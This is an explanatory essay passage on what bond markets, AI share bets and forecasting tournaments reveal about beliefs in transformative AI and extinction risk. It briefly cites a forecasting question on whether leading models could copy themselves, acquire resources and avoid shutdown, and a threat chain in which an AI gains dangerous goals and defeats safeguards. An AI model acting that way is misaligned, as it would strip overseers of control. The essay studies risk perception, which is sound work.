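At the end of 2022 the US government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of 1.6%. To see what rate AI forecasts would imply, Chow and colleagues assumed that transformative AI, once developed, would have a 15% chance of causing extinction and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% a year. Their model gives a real rate of 2.8% if transformative AI never comes. The table shows how much different forecasts add to that rate.

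| Forecast for transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% chance by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points |

Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were decisively rejecting the arrival of transformative AI within ten years and did not consider it highly likely even within 30 to 50. Either investors were right or real interest rates were much too low. Anyone who believed rates were too low could bet against long-term government bonds, which lose value when rates rise. A rise of three percentage points would cut the price of one fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by about 60%.

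A worried person could also borrow at the low rate and spend the money immediately, for example on AI safety research. This works even if catastrophe comes suddenly, before market prices reflect the risk, because the borrower has already spent the money. But she must repay the loan if she is wrong, and few lenders offer individuals the rate they offer the US government.

A small group probably could not have corrected the rate by trading. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds, so even a $17 billion bet would have equalled a thousandth of their holdings.

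The interest rate is also a much better measure of expected growth than of expected danger. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that transformative AI would cause extinction from zero to 100% in their model, the interest rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The difference is small because, in the model, a dollar saved for 30 years is worth very little today whether its owner will be dead or extremely rich.

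More moderate fears of extinction would barely affect real interest rates. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is slightly over 1% a year, so the formula adds about one percentage point to the real rate if every investor agrees with him. If only investors with a tenth of the wealth agreed and the others saw no risk, the effect would be roughly a tenth of a point. The 30-year real rate rose by two points during 2022, and Chow and colleagues thought the likely causes were inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Low rates in early 2023 were therefore evidence against explosive growth arriving soon, but very weak evidence against a 10% risk of extinction.

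The evidence for the theory is stronger for growth than for extinction. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared real rates with later growth in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher rates tended to precede faster growth. They found a similar link using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. For extinction, they had to rely on how individuals respond to the risk of their own death. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education when a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

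A whole society may not respond in the same way to a shared and disputed risk. A person who borrows heavily because she expects the world to end will be in trouble if it doesn't, so she may prefer to plan for survival. Fear of a disaster that leaves survivors could even lower interest rates, because people save more when they expect hard times. The formula leaves out this kind of saving.

By 31 March 2026 the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, its highest level in at least 20 years, according to Halperin in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He still thought that markets did not expect 30% growth within five, ten or perhaps even 20 years, although he considered such growth quite possible in the longer run. He also accepted that interest rates are too imprecise to show whether investors expect growth of 5% rather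 than 2% or 3%.

In the June 2026 version of their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish kept their main argument but also discuss conditions under which it would fail. For instance, uncertainty about future income can lower real rates, as can the arrival of new goods that give people a reason to save for later.

### Why bond yields fell when AI improved

If expectations of AI had caused the rise of about one percentage point in long-run real interest rates since 2020, rates should have jumped when new models came out. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested this in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* by measuring how four estimates of the long-run real rate changed in the three-day periods around important AI releases. Over those periods combined, the estimates fell by 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government borrowing explained only about a fifth of the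 rise since 2020, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) is the most detailed study of these releases. It covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and tracks US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it. A bond's yield is the return it offers at its current price, so the yield falls when investors bid the price up.

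On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model.

Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Chance alone would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time over the 15 trading days on either side of a release. Over 30 days on either side, the figure is about 13%, which is too high to rule out luck.

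The pattern is clearer when the releases are split by how the typical forecast moved on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases where the forecast moved the arrival of general AI closer. The odds of getting such a result by chance were below 1% for the shorter period and 4% for the longer one. Around the other 13, where the forecast moved further away, yields changed less, and the change could easily have been chance.

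This is fairly good evidence that AI news moves the bond market, but 30 events is a small sample. Some results lose statistical significance when two or three of the releases are left out. One date is especially hard to interpret, because GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

It is harder to explain why yields fell. According to the formula, yields should fall when investors expect slower growth or less risk of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that each release would have had to lower expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points for growth or 2.9 points for the chance of an extreme outcome. It is hard to see why investors would become so much more pessimistic about growth, or so much less worried about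 extinction, just as AI was advancing faster than forecasters expected.

Andrews and Farboodi could also rule out a change in extinction risk as the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds equally worthless, so a change in that risk alone should move their prices in the same proportion. But ordinary long-term bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones.

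The benefits of AI may go to people other than those who buy safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the real return on safe assets falls to near zero. Households that expect AI to take their jobs still want to save, and may want safe bonds even more than before.

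Another possibility is that AI makes rich people richer, and they save much of what they gain. Andrews and Farboodi cite Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026) for this idea. In his model, however, interest rates rise during the investment boom and fall only in the long run, so the model fits the evidence only if bond investors were already looking ahead to the period after the boom.

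Faster growth would also bring in more tax and make US government debt safer, which could lower its yield. In that case, the cost of insuring against a US default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change. They conclude that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

The same results have led to opposite conclusions. In September 2025, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* presented an earlier version of the study, covering releases in 2023 and 2024, and answered "No". By July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi thought that investors did take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because bonds with no direct connection to AI were responding to it.

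If they are right, low interest rates do not show that investors expect little from AI, which weakens Chow and colleagues' 2023 conclusion. An investor who bet against long-term bonds because she expected fast AI progress would also have tended to lose money around the releases that supported her view. A fall of 0.1 percentage points in yields raises the price of the bond fund that Chow and colleagues suggested betting against by about 2%. From the end of 2022 to March 2026, she would probably have made money overall, since real rates rose by more than a percentage point. But AI news does not seem to have caused that rise, so her profit would not have shown that she was right about AI.

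### Buying AI shares as insurance

Cowen treats a bet on falling prices as the natural hedge for someone who fears AI. But a worker who mainly fears losing her income to AI might do better to buy shares in the companies that would profit from replacing her.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models AI shares as a hedge against household losses from AI. In its main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household with 25% less than before (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). The dividends of listed AI companies more than triple, while those of other companies rise by 20%. Investors pay extra for AI shares because these pay most when households are worse off. With a 1% yearly chance of such an advance, AI shares cost roughly twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares.

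This insurance is incomplete because the public can't buy much of the AI capital that would gain the most value. Founders and early investors hold large private stakes in AI companies, and some of the companies that will displace workers may not exist yet. If households could buy all of this private AI capital, they could insure themselves fully, and most of the extra price of listed AI shares would disappear. Extinction risk also lowers the price, since the shares pay nothing if everyone is dead.

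AI agents generated most of the paper. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline, the tests that the agents had to pass and a preface, then chose the best of five drafts and corrected some errors by hand. He warns that one proposition, about whether households might choose to block AI development that would benefit society, is wrong as written and holds only if the model leaves out extinction. The pricing argument doesn't depend on that proposition, but Chen picked the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they don't show that fear of AI is what makes AI shares expensive.

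Still, the model is a good reply to Cowen's claim that only short positions show real belief. An investor might own AI shares because she fears AI or because she is excited about it, so her portfolio doesn't show which.

### Betting that AI shares cost too much

Investors can also bet against AI companies because they think the technology will disappoint, which is almost the opposite of thinking it will become too powerful to control. The table compares several bets under four possible futures.

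| Bet | AI disappoints investors | AI makes people much richer | AI causes a slow crisis while markets stay open | AI suddenly kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short AI shares | Gains | Probably loses | Could gain or lose | Pays nothing |
| Buy AI shares | Loses | Probably gains | Could gain or lose | Pays nothing |
| Buy puts on the whole market | Gains if the whole market crashes | Loses the premium | Gains if the whole market crashes | Pays nothing |
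| Borrow and spend now | Borrower must repay | Borrower can repay easily | Borrower probably has to repay | Borrower never repays |

Burry's recent bets belong in the first row. In November 2025 his firm disclosed puts on Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, and on the data-analysis company Palantir. Burry said that the Palantir options cost $9.2 million and gave him the right to sell five million shares at $50 each in 2027. At the time of the disclosure, the shares were trading at around four times that price. If Palantir became worthless, the options would pay $250 million, about 27 times their cost. This is the kind of far out-of-the-money put that Cowen recommends, but Burry argued that large technology companies were overstating their profits by overestimating how long their AI chips would stay useful, which has nothing to do with AI escaping control.

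Burry told his clients in late October that he would return their money, and in November he ended his firm's registration with the US financial regulator. He then no longer had clients who could force him to sell early, as his clients nearly did in 2006. He also no longer had to report his holdings, so there is no public record of how his bets have done since.

Other experienced short sellers were less sure that AI shares were overpriced. The Economist's *AI bubble fears in focus* interviewed three of them. Jim Chanos, who foresaw the collapse of the energy company Enron, saw signs of wild optimism but said only hindsight could show whether there was a bubble. Carson Block did not think there was a big bubble, because the most valuable companies' profits had grown so strongly. Andrew Left expected prices to deflate at some point but not to crash. All three agreed that nobody could predict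 when the market would turn. Left thought he could recognise the turn only after prices had fallen by 15% to 20%.

Few people make a career of short selling, partly because clients can withdraw their money. Chanos's firm was once the largest specialist in short selling, but it closed to outside investors in 2023 because clients had withdrawn so much. If AI shares are overpriced, such limits to arbitrage could help explain why they stay that way.

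A crash in AI shares would be weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. In Caballero's model, investors overestimate what AI will earn, which leads companies to build more data centres and other equipment than they otherwise would. Share prices later fall, but if the boom lasted long enough, the equipment remains and the economy keeps using it. Burry could therefore be right about share prices even if AI is as dangerous as some people fear.

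### Whether profits changed anyone's mind

Some people who worry about AI have made money by betting that it would improve quickly. The best-known example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and in 2024 published a long essay arguing that AI could match human experts by about 2027 and warning that nobody yet knew how to control systems much more capable than people. He then started a hedge fund named after the essay, Situational Awareness, to invest based on his forecast. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of the year. Many of its clients had agreed to leave their money in for years, which protected it from the kind of redemptions that hurt Burry.

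The fund's profits were some evidence that Aschenbrenner understood AI progress better than most investors, though six months is a short record and other people who bought AI shares did well too. The profits were hardly evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Two investors who agree that AI will be powerful, but disagree about whether it will be safe or deadly, can both expect AI companies to grow quickly in the meantime. When the shares rise, neither has a reason to adopt the other's view.

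When worried people told Cowen that their profits on Nvidia shares proved them right, he listed this among the bad answers to his challenge. He was right that such profits are weak evidence about catastrophe. But the puts he recommends would be an equally poor test for anyone who expects a sudden catastrophe, because they would lose their premiums every year until it came and then be unable to collect.

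Forecasting contests, like financial markets, can't reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction. But a trader who correctly bets on fast AI progress gets paid before any catastrophe, and she can spend the money on safety research without first convincing other investors that AI is dangerous.

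## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels on AI risk

Traders who expect an AI catastrophe have to put up money and wait. Forecasters in a tournament only have to write down a number and explain it, so they avoid most of the obstacles that hold back a well-founded minority in a market. The organisers can also pay people to argue well. If people worried about AI still can't persuade careful sceptics, lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason.

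### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about whether humanity would survive to 2100.

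In the tournament's four stages, participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters or experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate. Experts who were worried about AI risk therefore had a financial reason to explain their views clearly.

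The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means at least 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The AI figures come from the AI experts, and the figures for any cause come from experts in all the subjects.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| A catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
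| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is rather than about AI itself.

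Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side of the debate materially changed the other's views in four months.

But the tournament was a weaker test of persuasion than it sounds. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Participants mostly argued in written comments, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another, Peter McCluskey, admitted he had been unprepared to explain to intelligent sceptics why he thought people were underrating AI.

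The experts may also have been unusually worried to begin with. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats extinction risk as a priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody has a proven way to get people to estimate very small probabilities. The estimates of 3% and 0.38% show which group was more worried, but neither is a reliable measure of the risk.

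### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group had given to results AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
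| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four questions depended on language models improving faster than most people expected, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If they were, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. Their combined strength is probably closer to that of a single question, which favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1.

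By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Producing a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

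Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but a typical participant did no better than someone who simply predicted no change or extended the current trend. These two simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. This result is no reason to dismiss rare dangers, because a rule that never predicts a disaster will look accurate until one occurs.

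Forecasters' short-range accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their views on long-range risk. People worried about AI therefore can't claim that the tournament's best forecasters agreed with them, nor can sceptics use the superforecasters' general record to dismiss the danger. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

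### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with fewer people and much more time for each. It used an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and find evidence that would change their minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people they expected to be worried about AI, many of them through the funder, Open Philanthropy. They matched them with 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. All the sceptics had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament.

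The question was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year.

Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the typical worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read a long series of essays on why AI might be dangerous, and they questioned specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Moderators stepped in when written discussions became hostile.

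| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

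Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. At the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and these lists largely matched the ones the other group had written for itself. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and people can summarise an argument without fully grasping it. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris he saw no evidence that people would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours on the question.

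The two groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100. The worried group also saw a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next 1,000 years.

The two groups disagreed mainly about timing. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected that some important tasks would need people for a long time, that robots would improve slowly, and that society would be slow to adopt new technology or would choose not to use it.

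Several sceptics also thought their own estimates were high enough to justify action. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one said. An institution could accept the sceptics' numbers and still spend much more on safety research. But it would have far less reason to stop AI development this year, because a danger that is probably centuries away leaves time to prepare.

### Looking for evidence that would settle it

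The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for events before 2030 that might change people's minds, and turned the best into forecasting questions. The most useful question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%.

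If the answer was yes, the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it was no, the median worried participant's would fall from 25% to about 23%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the answer should narrow the gap between each worried participant and each sceptic, allowing for how likely each answer was. For a typical pair, the expected gap fell from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. A "yes" would widen that pair's gap, because the worried person's estimate would rise by far more than the sceptic's. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the case in which METR finds nothing and the worried person lowers their estimate slightly.

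A small expected change in a forecast partly follows from arithmetic. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that it will later rise to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. So a sceptic who barely changes her estimate in eight weeks isn't necessarily stubborn. The test of her open-mindedness is whether she changes it when something she considered very unlikely happens.

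The groups also trusted different people. The sceptics would learn most from whether superforecasters had become more worried by 2030. The worried group would learn most from whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers had halved their own estimates, but this would not change the typical sceptic's view at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants would take a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence, although the pattern looks a little like reputational herding.

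### Long chains of argument

The sceptics most often objected that extinction requires many things to go wrong in turn. For example, it might require that people build an AI far more capable than themselves, that the AI acquires dangerous goals, that safeguards fail, that the AI gains enough physical power to act, and that nobody survives. If each step has a 40% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 1%. The sceptics added that detailed theories of the future usually turn out wrong, and that this one had little direct evidence.

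The worried group answered that survival also requires a long chain of events. Researchers must learn how to control very capable AIs, companies must use what they learn, governments must restrain the companies that don't, and all of this must keep working as AIs improve. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is about 41%. One worried participant also denied that the basic argument was long, saying that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, seem to be making progress, and don't know how to control what it would want.

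Both calculations are correct, but each depends on an assumption about what happens if a step fails. The sceptics started from the fact that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Someone who tends to give every step a middling probability can also make either outcome look unlikely by dividing it into more steps. The multiplication is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and most of the disagreement is about which of these histories is the better guide.

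Readers argued about this when the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary online. One thought the worried group's failure to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records was a very bad sign for its case. He wrote that the superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%, whereas safety researchers might want to believe that their work was among the most important in history. Another reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who expects the past to continue. The first agreed but pointed out that needing a long argument doesn't make the argument any more reliable.

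The sceptics had no fund to protect and no employer who profited from AI, so their resistance is some evidence that the case for a high risk before 2100 was weak, or at least depended on assumptions they had no reason to share. But the organisers chose them because they had already rejected that case in 2022. People with no recorded opinion would have made a fairer panel. The superforecasters had also earned their reputations mostly on questions about the next two years, and there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over several decades.

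### How a median can hide a minority

Organisations that consult a panel usually want a single number, called a *forecasting aggregate*, and often use the median. Suppose 20 forecasters estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and some say 30% while the rest say 0.5%. The table shows three ways to combine their answers.

| Forecasters at 30% | Forecasters at 0.5% | Median | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
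|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 9 | 11 | 0.5% | 13.8% | 3.6% |
| 11 | 9 | 30% | 16.7% | 5.5% |

The geometric mean of odds turns each probability into odds, so 30% becomes 3 to 7. It then multiplies the 20 odds together, takes the twentieth root and turns the result back into a probability.

The panel's median forecast is 0.5%, the same as if the three worried forecasters had agreed with everyone else, and it would still be 0.5% if they had said 90%. A reader who sees only the median would not know that they disagreed, even though nobody silenced or punished them. The median would jump to 30% if eight more forecasters came to agree with them, so a panel's published forecast can stay the same for years while more of its members become worried.

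There are still good reasons to use the median. In the 2022 tournament it was much more accurate than the typical individual forecast, and one careless or attention-seeking person can't distort it. By contrast, a single forecast of 100% adds about five percentage points to the average of 20 people. A single very low forecast can drag down the geometric mean. One sceptic in the 2023 project started at 0.0000001%. Replacing one of the 17 forecasts of 0.5% with hers would lower the geometric mean from 1.0% to about 0.45%.

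Whether the average or the median is better depends on why people disagree, which no formula can determine. If an institution believes that one camp is right, and that there is a 15% chance it is the worried camp, it should use the average of 4.9%, because that equals 0.15 × 30% + 0.85 × 0.5%. If the three high answers are probably mistakes, the median makes more sense.

Publishing the whole range of answers would at least keep the minority visible. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, goes further and argues that a single probability is often the wrong tool because people mostly don't know the odds. It gives the example of a die with some of its sides hidden. If one side has a star and three others might, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six but could be as high as four in six. Reporting both numbers separates what people know from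 what they can't rule out. For AI, however, the upper number might be too high to help an institution much in deciding what to do.

### Surprisingly popular answers

In 2017 Dražen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way for a minority to win a vote when it knows something the majority doesn't. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted, which they call the *surprisingly popular* one.

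Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes because the city is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most others to get it wrong. Suppose 60% say yes and predict that 80% of people will say yes, while the other 40% say no and predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 76%, but only 60% chose it. "No" is therefore more popular than people predicted, so the method picks it.

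Prelec and his colleagues tested this method on questions with known answers, including state capitals and medical diagnoses, and it made about a fifth fewer errors than a simple majority vote. It works best when the minority has knowledge that others lack and understands why they lack it.

The "surprisingly popular" method, which selects the answer that more people give than the panel predicted on average, is much harder to apply to AI risk. Suppose 15% of a panel say that the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 10%. They predict that 25% of the panel will agree with them, while everyone else predicts 10%. The average prediction is about 12%, so the method selects the minority's answer. Now suppose the minority publishes an open letter that attracts attention. Nobody changes their view of AI, but the others now predict that 15% of the panel will give the minority's answer. The average prediction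 rises to 16.5%, which is above the actual 15%, so the method no longer selects that answer.

Nobody can look up the right answer about extinction, as they can for the Philadelphia question, so nobody could tell whether the method had found hidden knowledge or only that respondents had misjudged how many people are worried. The method also assumes that people disagree because they have seen different evidence. The groups in the 2023 project had read much of the same material and still disagreed, mainly about how to interpret it.

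### Why survival settles so little

Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to forecasting extinction risk, because accurate feedback comes slowly and good substitutes for the final outcome are hard to find.

A forecaster who wants the best score should put the chance of human extinction at zero, whatever she believes, because her forecast can be scored only if people survive. Scoring rules normally encourage honesty by penalizing false confidence when an unlikely event happens, but nobody could apply that penalty after extinction.

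Waiting does little to settle the disagreement either. Suppose one forecaster thinks the risk of extinction is 1% a year and another thinks it is 0.01%. The first gives humanity a 95.1% chance (0.99⁵) of surviving the next five years, and the second gives it a 99.95% chance. If humanity survives, the *likelihood ratio* of the first view to the second, which compares how well they predicted what happened, is about 0.95. Survival would favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1 only after about 300 years.

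The organisers of the 2022 tournament tried to get around this problem by also paying bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts. They could score these predictions immediately, and wanted to learn whether people who are good at making them are also better at long-range forecasting. The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe from every source. Their lower estimates may be more accurate, or these participants may only have understood the group well.

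Paying experts to predict other people's answers doesn't punish dissent as long as the organisers ask for those predictions separately from the experts' own forecasts. A worried expert can say that she expects most people to answer 1% and still give 20% as her own view. But if an institution judged her by how close her own forecast came to the group's, she would have an incentive to move it towards theirs.

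### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

Another approach is to question the same people repeatedly and see what changes their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who answer new questions about AI every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

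In summer 2025 the panel rated how much AI would matter to society by 2040 on a scale of technologies that runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The panel answered again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

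The superforecasters' larger rise suggests that they noticed how much they had underestimated AI. In 2022 they expected AI to win an olympiad gold medal in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. By spring 2026 they expected slightly faster progress than the experts did, predicting that by 2028 AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, while the experts predicted 2030. AI's results changed their forecasts more than months of argument had. Still, 74% of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one point of their earlier rating on the ten-point scale, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

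In May and June 2026, while Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model was drawing attention to dangerous capabilities, the panel was asked about catastrophic risk. The question was whether AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, a scale similar to that used in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, published that September, gave the experts' median probability as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their answers for two possible futures. In the slow one, AI is no more than a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

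| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress raised the median estimate for 2100 fivefold. Both the more and the less worried forecasters thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into action before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

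The experts on the panel predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and their average answer was 23%. The panel's first report misstated this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The institute corrected the report after a reader pointed out the difference, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Although this is the panel's best-known figure on rapid progress, it doesn't show how likely the panel thinks rapid progress is.

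The institute published no earlier answers to the catastrophe question, so nobody can tell whether the experts became more afraid as they came to expect more from AI. Their 5% estimate for 2100 is well below the 12% that AI experts gave for a similar catastrophe in the 2022 tournament. But the tournament drew a different group, including many people who were already worried about extinction, so the lower number may reflect who answered rather than any new evidence that AI is safe.

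The panel thought smaller disasters were far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The public's estimate was 35%. Superforecasters therefore do expect AI to cause serious accidents and attacks, most often through failures of critical infrastructure or hacking.

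The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* sounded much more alarmed partly because that study used a far lower threshold for catastrophe. Its main forecast also assumed that nobody acted to reduce the risk. With practical precautions, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years fell from 18 to five, according to the University of Queensland (2026). An institution that reads only the headlines could take the experts' estimate for the next few years to be either 0.3% or more than 10%.

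The panel's median expert also saw a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension didn't count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models, but it was close to what the experts had thought might take several years.

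Since September 2026 the institute has also asked AI models for their forecasts. In July one of them had matched superforecasters on the institute's test of short-range accuracy. Four leading models gave a median forecast for an AI catastrophe of 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two figures are more than twice the human experts'. For 2050 the models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so they disagreed with each other about as much as with the panel. An AI model has no career to protect, so in that respect it is freer than an expert to depart from the consensus. But it learned from people's writing, including the arguments of both sides in this debate, so its forecast isn't independent evidence that the worried minority is right.

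## Persuading the funders of AI safety work

A charitable funder has to decide this year who gets its money, even if forecasters go on disagreeing about AI for decades. A handful of people usually make that decision, so someone who is worried about AI may need to convince only one of them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, was unconvinced for years before he made AI risk one of its main causes, and he published his reasons for both positions.

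### What Karnofsky rejected in 2012

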